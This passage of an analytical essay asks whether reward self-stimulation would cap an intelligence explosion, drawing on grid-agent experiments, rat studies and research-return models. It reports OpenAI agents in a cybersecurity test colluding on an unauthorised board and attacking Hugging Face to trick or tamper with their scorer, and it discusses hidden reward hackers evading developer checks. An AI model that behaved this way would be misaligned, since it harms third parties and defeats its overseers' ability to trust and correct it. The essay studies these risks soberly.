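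The agents' behaviour was close to random, and when their needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than an agent choosing at random would, so it would be misleading to say they became addicted to it. Metoyer describes them more cautiously as having failed to learn the task. He suggests, but did not test, that moving at random already satisfied an agent's needs so well that frequent small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

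Metoyer also charged the agents for each use of the reset:

| Charge per use | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 |

In a simplified version of the task, a perfect planner would stop using the reset once the penalty for it exceeded about 0.011, so a penalty of 0.1 is well above what the reset is worth. Agents with no needs, rewarded only for reaching the goal, learned the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs therefore helped agents learn, but made learning worse when they could satisfy those needs without a penalty.

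Metoyer wrote down his predictions before each main round of experiments, and the results failed to support 9 of his 23 hypotheses. He had expected agents to keep using the reset at a charge of 0.1, with only about 3 runs in 20 learning the task. He had also expected agents to stop pursuing a goal they had partly learned to reach, but this happened in only 7 of the 77 runs in which agents found the goal and later failed. In the other runs, agents had reached the goal by chance and never learned how to reach it. Some of his other failed predictions were about farming, in which an agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again for the relief. Farming appeared in the first task, and he expected it in the second, but it never lasted there.

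These failures make the result more believable and show how hard it is to predict a learner's behavior from the behavior its reward favors. The experiment covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, with almost the same settings throughout. Different exploration settings might have changed the outcome.

### A shortcut that took days

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, published a summary under the same title (2026).

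About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agent that started the board had decided it couldn't solve its task legitimately, and more than 50 agents were posting within hours. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

When the investigators read the agents' reasoning, they found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some agents did want to steal solutions to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's earlier account, which gave this as the motive for the break-in.

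Greenblatt says that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. That mistake largely explains the prolonged effort, including the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents clearly cared about their scores, but it is less clear that each wanted a high score for itself. Some recruited others to end their runs early so that the group could learn more about the scorer. An agent that wanted only its own reward would have had little reason to agree. Those that agreed may have cared about the group's success, or they may have just gone along with a request. Their written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence either way, because models don't always act on what they write.

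The investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI has described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May. However, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, which is far more evidence about motive than outsiders usually get.

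### Why some systems stall and others get to work

Both the systems that stopped making progress and those that worked for days could get reward without doing the task, but their shortcuts were very different.

| System | What the shortcut took | Would it keep working? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading language models | Writing a high number | Yes | Grades rose, and accuracy didn't |
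| Grid agents with a free reset | One action | Yes | Almost none learned the task |
| Grid agents charged 0.1 per reset | One action and a charge | Yes | All learned the task |
| OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym | Days of joint work | They feared that the scorer would reject it | They tried to understand and trick the scorer |

What a system has to give up to take the shortcut seems to matter most. The two rows for grid agents are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in this respect. The other rows also differ in how capable the systems were. Nobody offered the ExploitGym agents a button that would give them a perfect score permanently and require them to give up nothing, so we don't know whether they would have ignored it. Comparing only the first and last rows therefore doesn't show that more capable systems are less likely to stall, which would contradict the ceiling argument.

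A shortcut is worth taking only if it takes less effort than the honest task. A model that can add two single-digit numbers instantly has no use for a hack that takes an hour. The agent that started the message board thought its task was impossible, and an agent in that position may find almost any hack worthwhile. As developers give AI systems longer and harder tasks, hacks that take days of skilled work will become worth attempting. Such cheating also makes it harder to measure how long a task a model can complete. Task length doesn't explain the grid agents' failure, because they could have reached the goal in about 17 steps, yet those with a free reset wandered for more than 600.

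It also matters whether the same hack works on the next task. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a hack takes 1,000/c hours for a system with ability c, and that the system can double its ability in 10 hours. At c = 100, a single hack takes 10 hours. Doubling first would bring the total to 15 hours, so a system that needs only one hack carries it out right away. A system that expects 100 tasks, each needing a new hack, would need 1,000 hours at its current ability, but only 510 if it doubled its ability first.

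In general, a system that needs N hacks gains by doubling its ability, c, as long as 1,000N/2c is more than 10, so it stops growing when c reaches 50N. That limit is 50 with one hack, as before, and 5,000 with 100. Even a system that does nothing but hack its evaluators can therefore have good reason to keep improving if those evaluators keep changing.

A language model in training is in roughly that situation. It meets thousands of tasks with different graders, and a high score on one doesn't carry over to the next. Training strengthens the habit of finding out what the present grader rewards and supplying it, as Cohen's game-playing agent does with unfamiliar video games. Greater ability helps with that. When a hack that takes skill succeeds during training, training also strengthens the skills it required, though skill at deceiving a scorer may be little use for designing better AI.

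So the ceiling argument's first premise now looks partly true of some language models, since reinforcement learning can make them seek what their graders reward. The third premise, that altering the reward takes less effort than any further task, held for the self-grading models and the grid agents because the experimenters had built in a shortcut that took no effort and was always available. The grid agents resumed learning when using the shortcut carried a small penalty. Both kinds of system fit Manheim's version of the argument better than Bach's.

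For the agents in ExploitGym, the third premise failed even though they had a cheat that worked on every task. They thought that something would check how they had got their answers, so they expected a penalty for cheating. Whether such a system stalls depends on the penalty it *expects*, and it may keep working long after it could have stopped.

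## How evolution, competition and developers remove agents that self-stimulate

The fifth premise of the ceiling argument is that no other system carries on when one stops. This is true only if every lineage stops, meaning every agent and any successors that people or machines build from it, or if an agent that stops prevents all the others from continuing.

The ceiling argument's picture of an idle agent comes from experiments on laboratory rats. Yampolskiy repeats the usual account, that the rats lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and died early. He adds that direct stimulation never produces tolerance and that the appetite for it seems insatiable. The original experiments support parts of this, but only for some rats in some conditions.

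### What the rats did

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, first demonstrated self-stimulation. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, showed how much the effect depends on where the electrode is. Each press of a pedal gave the rat at most half a second of current. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, while those with one near the front of the forebrain pressed about 200 times. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought more current at 36 of the sites and avoided it at 11.

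When rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus had the pedal for a day or two without a break, they pressed it for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain pressed much less when they had the pedal all day. One, with its electrode in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the pedal all day. Olds thought such animals had had enough. The title of the 1954 paper names the septal area, but the insatiable rat of popular accounts had its electrode somewhere else.

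Tolerance is a separate question, because an animal can get enough stimulation for one day without needing a stronger current a month later. The evidence on tolerance supports the popular claim better. In daily one-hour sessions, Olds's rats usually kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as he tested them. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat constant access for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the test ended. But it must have taken breaks to drink, because a rat can't live for 20 days without water.

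The starving rats come from experiments in which rats were fed only once a day. *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior* (Panksepp, 1967) cites two studies from 1965 in which rats could stimulate themselves during that feeding session. They preferred the current to the food and in effect starved, though this depended on where the electrode was placed. A rat that spends its only mealtime pressing a lever will starve even if it would have eaten an hour later. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues, 2015) notes that later experiments got similar results without brain stimulation, in rats that lived in activity wheels and had restricted access to food.

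Furlanetti and colleagues stimulated 12 rats continuously for three to six weeks and always left food in the cage. The rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4–6% of their weight, then regained it while the stimulation continued. For the first few days, most of them explored their cages more than before, which suggests they had not lost interest in their surroundings.

These results show that the current itself doesn't stop a rat from eating. They can't show what a rat would do if it had to keep working for the current, because the experimenters controlled it and the rats never had to choose between food and a lever. The paper acknowledges that this is a crucial difference from the older studies, but it still goes too far in claiming that the results "unambiguously refute" the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat.

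Panksepp's experiment gives the popular account some support. He pumped fluid into the stomachs of four rats after every fifth press to test whether a full stomach would make them stop. Two began to take long pauses, but the other two kept pressing. One was still pressing when the sugar solution in its stomach had added 21% to its weight, and it was dead by the next morning, possibly from dehydration. So a strong enough reward can make an animal ignore signals from its own body, though this rat had far too much food.

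These experiments are among the best evidence for the ceiling argument's third and fourth premises. Some of Olds's rats endured at least twice as much pain for the current as very hungry rats would for food, and they didn't use the reward for anything else. But the experiments provide very little evidence about the fifth premise. A rat can press a lever all day only because someone has implanted the electrode, supplied the current and kept predators out of the room, and that person also decides when the session ends.

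*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) repeats an unpublished story about macaques that refused to let go of the device that delivered their brain stimulation. The experimenter wasn't strong enough to pry it from a monkey's grip and had to wait. Eventually a mechanic at the air-force base where the experiment took place used an aeroplane's landing-gear motor to pull the device away, so that people could go on with their work even though the monkey still wanted its reward.

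### The few people with electrodes

Very few people have been able to stimulate their own brains as the rat could. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes an experiment that Robert Heath's psychosurgery group at Tulane University published in 1963. The group implanted electrodes in eight brain structures of a 35-year-old man and gave him a lever and a button, each of which activated one electrode. The researchers kept changing the connected electrodes and the strength of the stimulation, so he never had steady access to the best stimulation.

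Doctors have since stimulated part of the brain's reward system to treat depression. Furlanetti and colleagues describe a clinical trial in patients whom other treatments hadn't helped. The doctors stimulated a branch of the same bundle of nerve fibres that Furlanetti and colleagues stimulated in their rats, and the patients' symptoms fell quickly and stayed down. Since depression weakens people's motivation to pursue their goals, this treatment should make patients more active. But the doctors set the current, and the patients started out ill. We can't learn from either this trial or Heath's experiment what a healthy person would do with unlimited access to a strong current.

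### Why most people don't give up everything else

There is much more evidence about milder shortcuts. Yampolskiy counts drugs, pornography, films and video games as ways for people to trigger their rewards without doing what the rewards evolved to encourage. Contraception is an especially clear example. Sex evolved to be pleasurable because it produced children, and people now routinely use contraception to have the pleasure without the children. They still build houses and do physics, and some probably do more of this work because they have fewer children to look after.

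Bach's theorem doesn't describe such people well. Someone who spends ten years on a difficult proof could have got pleasure from alcohol with much less effort. People may choose the proof for several reasons, which have different implications for AI.

People have poor access to their own reward systems. They can't edit their neurons, and drugs are a crude substitute because they wear off and often make people ill. If poor access is the main reason most people don't wirehead, human history is weak evidence against the ceiling argument, because an AI might be able to change its reward directly. But it can't be the whole explanation, since alcohol is cheap and legal in many countries and most adults who could drink all day don't.

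Another reason is that people care about things in the world. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its user a simulated life better than the real one. Anyone who refuses to plug in seems to want something besides good experiences. Yampolskiy thinks that strong goals protect people from wireheading, citing Gandhi and Mother Teresa as examples. He also says that drug use falls when people find a purpose, such as raising a child, and is more common among people who have lost or achieved a great goal. This is plausible, but he gives no figures to support it.

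Yampolskiy also cites Kanazawa and Hellberg's finding that smarter people are more likely to experiment with drugs. He explains it by saying that intelligent agents without a fixed goal explore more. Trying a drug would not stop someone from becoming more capable unless they gave up everything else for it, so the finding does little to support the ceiling argument, though a defender of that argument might see it as a sign that intelligence leads to wireheading.

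Societies also discourage wireheading. Laws restrict drugs and gambling, religions condemn them, and counsellors help people stop. These restraints depend on plenty of people who aren't wireheading and who object when others do. Yampolskiy doubts that outside rules would work well on intelligent machines, but he thinks a network of machines might police its own members. For example, if a future AI consisted of several connected minds, one that received none of the extra reward could notice that another was wireheading and correct it.

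Finally, natural selection could remove people who self-stimulate. In Larry Niven's stories, wireheading is so easy and deadly that people without self-control gradually disappear from the population. Real drugs and contraceptives have probably not had much of this effect yet, because the modern ones have existed for only a few generations. Selection therefore explains little of how people behave today, but it could become important if these shortcuts to reward got much better.

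Poor access probably explains why nobody lives like Olds's rats, and goals and social rules probably explain why most people with access to drugs still do other things. So the human evidence counts against the claim that any intelligent creature will take the easiest pleasure available. We can infer much less from it about an AI that values only its reward and can set that reward to anything it likes.

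The fifth premise, however, depends more on how many agents self-stimulate than on why some do and others don't. Science can continue without some of its scientists. If a third of all physicists started using heroin, research would slow down, but the rest would train replacements.

### What developers do with an idle system

Owners would easily notice an AI that wireheads and goes idle, because it stops doing the work they pay for. Wei Dai replied to Manheim that they would switch it off and try another design. He also argued that people want AIs that do something other than hack their rewards, so developers will secure whatever an AI is hacking even if safety researchers refuse to help. He didn't expect this to slow them down much. If he is right, Manheim's safety valve only delays more capable AI. Manheim replied that he had mostly wanted to point out an effect he hadn't seen anyone mention,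 and that it might change which safety work is worth doing.

The length of the delay depends on how often new designs succeed. If each attempt took a month and had a 10% chance of producing a system that keeps improving, developers would need ten months on average. If the chance were one in 1,000, they would need more than 80 years, which would be a limit for most practical purposes.

But developers can see how the last system failed and change the design to fix it, rather than picking a new one at random. Eurisko needed only a small change of this kind, and so did Metoyer's grid agents. Those were simple systems with simple faults, and a system that can outwit its developers would be harder to repair. Even so, developers learn something from each failure, so their chance of success should usually rise from one attempt to the next.

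Developers might also stop trying to build highly intelligent machines. Yampolskiy mentions the worry that if all sufficiently intelligent machines satisfied themselves directly, nobody would have a reason to pay for them. The fifth premise would then hold, but only if every company and government reached the same conclusion and stuck to it. One participant in the discussion of Manheim's argument imagined an AI that wants current in its circuits and hacks into nuclear weapons to create an electromagnetic pulse. The AI would destroy itself, and the disaster might frighten everyone else into stopping. He expected that after a less disastrous failure, someone would try again within weeks.

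Another participant thought that a builder would keep making wireheading harder until the AI killed the builder and wireheaded anyway. This might limit AI progress by leaving nobody to make the next attempt. But the AI would have to be capable enough to kill people who were trying to control it, so this limit would not keep AI weak.

### Repairs that leave the hidden hackers

Developers can discard only the failures they notice. Suppose a company has 100 versions of its bug-repairing agent. Sixty do honest work, 30 hack their scores in obvious ways, and ten hack them while doing enough real work to avoid suspicion. The company runs a check that catches 90% of the obvious hackers and 10% of the hidden ones. It discards the agents it catches and replaces them with copies of its highest scorers. Because hacking raises the score, these are all hackers, and the company copies the remaining obvious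 and hidden ones in proportion to their numbers.

| Type of agent | At the start | After the check | After refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Obvious hacker | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Hidden hacker | 10 | 9 | 30 |

There are as many hackers at the end as at the start, but three quarters of them are now hidden. The company sees far fewer problems and may conclude that it has nearly solved them. No agent had to plan this, but a system that does plan could speed it up by disguising its cheating, as Claude Mythos did.

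The result would be better if the company filled the empty places with copies of agents it had inspected carefully, or if its check caught most of the hidden hackers. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that hackers always outscore honest agents. In practice, an honest agent might do so well that hacking would add nothing to its score.

This selection weakens the argument that wireheading limits an intelligence explosion, but it also makes AI less safe. The argument depends on systems that stop working altogether, and those are the easiest to remove. The systems that remain either have no inclination to hack their reward or still work well enough to hide it. Hiding it from better checks takes more ability, so developers' efforts to remove reward hackers could make the hidden ones more capable over successive generations.

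### Competition and the system without rivals

Even if some developers never repaired their idle systems, others would overtake them. Yampolskiy expects machines to compete for limited resources, and he thinks those that choose not to wirehead will probably keep improving themselves while those that wirehead will stagnate. Suppose ten companies start with equal computing power, the systems of nine go idle, and the tenth company doubles its computing power every year. After four years, the tenth has 16 times what it started with, which is more than all ten had at the start. Wireheading in 90% of systems would therefore make little difference in the long run.

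Competition selects for systems that keep competing, and these can include systems that wirehead. A far-sighted wireheading agent would also fight for resources to protect its reward, and so would any helper it had built. Competition does remove agents that take their reward and then ignore their rivals.

Yampolskiy expects this kind of competition among machines at or below human level, but he thinks a superintelligent system is more likely to end up as a "singleton", a dominant system with no rivals. It would then face no competitive penalty for wireheading. He is surely right that selection needs more than one competitor. But this exception applies only once a system is dominant, and a system would presumably have to pass human level to become dominant. The exception therefore allows growth to stop at a very high level of ability, but gives no reason to expect it to stop near human level.

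Dominance also has to last. If the system wireheads and ignores everything else, people can build another one, provided it has left them alive and free to do so. The singleton would hold back everyone else only if it kept watching for rivals and stopping them. It might manage this without growing further if its rivals were hopelessly weak, and the fifth premise would then be true. But people would be living under a machine that permits no competition, which is very different from a future in which AI lacks the motivation to be dangerous.

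### Silent civilisations

Some people apply the ceiling argument to the whole universe. Many stars are much older than the Sun, so one might expect some civilisation to have spread far enough for us to notice, but we have noticed none. Wireheading could explain this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox, if every advanced civilisation, or the AI that replaces it, eventually learns to satisfy itself and falls silent.

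Alexey Turchin, who proposed using wireheading as a fuse, wasn't convinced by this idea. He argued that a civilisation may contain many individuals, and that if most of them wirehead, the rest are under Darwinian pressure until the only survivors are those that can explore space without wireheading. He speculated that the survivors might be limited, specialised minds with very particular ways of thinking. Even a few of them could spread while everyone else stayed at home.

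The solution requires an extremely high rate of wireheading. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have reached the necessary level, and each has an independent 99% chance of wireheading completely. We should expect about ten exceptions. Each civilisation would need about a 99.93% chance of doing so for there to be a 50% chance of no exceptions. These chances may not be independent, because something about intelligence itself could push every civilisation towards wireheading. But proponents would then have to explain what that is, and Turchin's point about individuals would still apply within each civilisation.

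The silence is weak evidence that any alien civilization has wireheaded, because it has other possible explanations, such as life being extremely rare. A wireheaded AI that needed ever more matter to store or protect its reward would also spread, so if advanced AI usually ended up this way, we might expect to see some sign of it.

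## How an intelligence explosion would work and what it requires

The ceiling argument assumes that AI would keep getting more intelligent if wireheading didn't stop it. That may be wrong, because an intelligence explosion could fail if research became too difficult or there weren't enough computers, even if every system involved were fully committed to improving.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument has three premises, each of which allows for exceptions that he calls "defeaters":

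1. Someone will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long unless a defeater prevents it. In this argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument would still hold if the process were much slower than most people imagine when they hear "explosion".

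He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The third premise rests on Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers distinguishes situational defeaters, which are unfavourable circumstances such as a nuclear war that destroys laboratories, from motivational defeaters, which are a lack of sufficient motivation. Wireheading is a motivational defeater because a wireheaded system might be able to design its successor but not want to.

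The ceiling argument is therefore consistent with Chalmers's conclusion, which already makes an exception for systems that don't want to continue. According to the ceiling argument, that exception will nearly always apply. For it to apply, people would have to stop building machines too, since they also count as intelligent systems. The ceiling argument's fifth premise is much the same requirement.

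Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent an explosion as a defeater, because doing so would make his conclusion almost trivially true. If an AI+ tried as hard as it could but improvements were too hard to find, the third premise would be false. Most economic research on intelligence explosions is about this possibility.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Chalmers thought the biggest obstacle to AI was software, not hardware. Economists who model an intelligence explosion often hold the supply of computers fixed and ask whether better software alone could make progress accelerate.

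Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of computing can do, and let R be research effort. A standard model says that the growth rate of A is proportional to

Rᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

The exponent a measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

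If a fixed number of people do the research, R stays the same and growth slows as A rises. But if AI does the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(a − b). Progress accelerates if a is greater than b, meaning r = a/b is above 1.

The ratio r, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling effort doubles efficiency one and a half times. The number of AI researchers therefore grows by the same factor, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort.

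Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinite series of doublings takes about 7.7 years in total (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …), and efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point. If we swap the two exponents, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

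| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Ten doublings in total (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Twenty doublings in total (about a million-fold) | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |

If r is below 1, AI progress can't accelerate on its own, but AI could still improve a great deal before progress became slow. With r = 0.67, for example, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 20 years.

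### Why nothing becomes infinite

Models of this kind have failed before. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) mentions a well-known 1960 model in which the world's population, if it kept growing faster and faster, would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

The growth model also treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on the "generation time", the time it takes one system to produce its improved successor. A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large each one is. Infinite growth in a finite time would therefore require infinitely many generations, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero.

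In the example with r = 1.5, the 19th doubling takes about 30 days and the 30th takes less than a week. If developers need at least a month to train and test a new system, the formula starts to become inaccurate around the 19th doubling. By then, software would be about 260,000 times as efficient as at the start. Growth could stay faster than exponential after that if the improvement factor kept rising from one monthly generation to the next.

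The laws of physics also set a limit. Chalmers accepts this but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near it. The infinity in the model is best read as a sign that some factor the model leaves out must start to limit growth before the 7.7 years are up. We can't infer from it what that factor will be or how capable AI will be when that happens.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Tadepalli (2026) did this for present-day AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His main measure of efficiency is how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He pooled it with three estimates based on training and concluded that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort, measured by staff numbers at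 leading AI companies, grows about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors gives 0.92/0.86, or an r of 1.07.

He compares this with earlier estimates by other researchers:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Present-day AI (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
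| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above 1. (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose work popularised this use of r, gave a range of 1 to 4.) The estimates depend heavily on how fast software has improved, which is hard to measure. Tadepalli's method would give an r of about 0.5 if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year and about 2.3 if it grew 7.5-fold, and he considers both rates possible.

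Almost all this evidence also comes from a time when humans did the research. The model assumes that AI researchers would face the same returns and that r would stay constant for many doublings, but either assumption could be wrong.

### Tasks that only people can do

The simple growth model assumes that AI can do all the research, and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that the second assumption implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

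Suppose research consists of ten equally large tasks, all of them essential, and AI takes over nine. The human researchers all move to the tenth task and finish it ten times as fast. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes, because it is limited by how fast humans do the tenth task. Research can speed up further only if AI takes over part of that task too.

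Tadepalli models a looser version of this bottleneck, in which progress on one task partly makes up for a lack of progress on another. In his model, AI never takes over every task, but the share left to people has to shrink quickly enough for an intelligence explosion to occur. He uses METR's "time horizon" to estimate how quickly that share is shrinking. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On his assumptions, each time the time horizon doubles, AI automates about 60% of the work that still requires people.

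The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, though Tadepalli attributes only 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing. The growth from software still seems fast enough for an intelligence explosion. This requires returns on capability above 1, and his central estimate is 3.45, with a range from 0.6 to 8.2. When he ran simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, efficiency and capability both grew fast enough in 49% of them, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations.

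The capability estimate assumes that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI, so I give it less weight than the efficiency estimate.

Some short tasks may be hard to automate for other reasons. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites an essay in which Anthropic says current systems are good at carrying out research but much weaker at choosing which problems matter.

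AI might also speed up only part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each use half the computing, and AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing. Total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving until the other step becomes more efficient too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a "growth spurt". A growth spurt could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion while it lasts.

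### Whether research would run out of computing

AI researchers need computers both to run on and to do experiments. If they could make up for a shortage of computing by designing experiments more carefully, research labour and computing would be substitutes. If every promising idea eventually needed a large test, the two would be complements, and a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use the same computers.

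In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes and an explosion requires only that a is greater than b, as before. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing caps research effort. Progress then accelerates only if b is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative b fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion without help from AI.

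One estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company should multiply its research computing per employee by 2^σ. The estimate was 2.58, which means about six times as much computing per employee and makes computing and labor strong substitutes.

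Whitfill and Wu's other specification accounts for the growing size of the best models. An experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 might reveal very little about a model thousands of times larger. They therefore replaced the amount of research computing with the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

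The data can't settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs took 10%. A different ratio would matter only if it changed over time, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

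The more optimistic estimate also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu changed that calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that decides whether limited computing would prevent an explosion.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. His examples from other fields include drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. In computer hardware, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research.

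These examples show that b is greater than zero, which the growth model already assumes, but they don't show that r is below 1. Moore's law is fairly encouraging for people who expect an explosion. If hardware capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. Hardware therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Chip research had to get its extra effort from outside, but AI that did its own research could supply it.

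Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. An explosion requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far beyond people, and he argues that such an unusual claim needs especially strong evidence. An r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, is too uncertain to provide it. But it isn't good evidence against an explosion either, so it favors being unsure over his view that the hypothesis is clearly false.

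### Benthall on prediction

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an intelligent system has to be good at prediction, and that it can't improve its predictions very far by changing only itself. He considers four ways in which it might try:

- It could calculate more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
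- It could start with better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

He also gives a simple model in which the difficulty of improvement rises in proportion to intelligence. A system ten times as intelligent puts in ten times the effort, but each improvement is ten times as hard, so its intelligence grows by the same amount each year as before.

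Benthall is right that these limits exist, but he doesn't say how close present systems are to them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2's performance in its initial training by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Some of that reduction may have come from better data, which would fit Benthall's argument. Even so, it suggests there was a lot of room for improvement below the limits.

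The third limit is also less strict for a series of systems than for one. A system may be unable to choose its own starting assumptions intelligently, but it can learn from experiments which assumptions work well and build them into its successor. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive. It best supports the idea that an explosion would depend on access to data and hardware, and people could control both.

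### Hutter on what would explode

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, raised a different problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. He asked what an intelligence explosion would mean and distinguished it from an explosion of speed. If a simulated society and everything in it ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice no difference. Outsiders would see it produce a thousand years of work in a year, even if nobody in it had become more intelligent.

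The growth model is open to this objection because A measures efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that such a model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they needn't be more intelligent than the first. The paper treats the model as a lower bound, since AI could also use its research to become more intelligent.

Measuring intelligence directly doesn't solve the problem, because the same progress can correctly be described as steady or accelerating, depending on the scale. For example, a chess program that gains 400 rating points a year improves at a steady rate on the rating scale. But each gain of 400 points multiplies its odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so those odds grow exponentially.

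One reply is to measure something we can count, such as how many months of skilled human research AI can do in a day. An explosion in that quantity would matter however we defined intelligence. But the explosion might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but improves much more slowly at most other valuable work.

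### What AI companies report

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. All of the figures in this table are self-reported.

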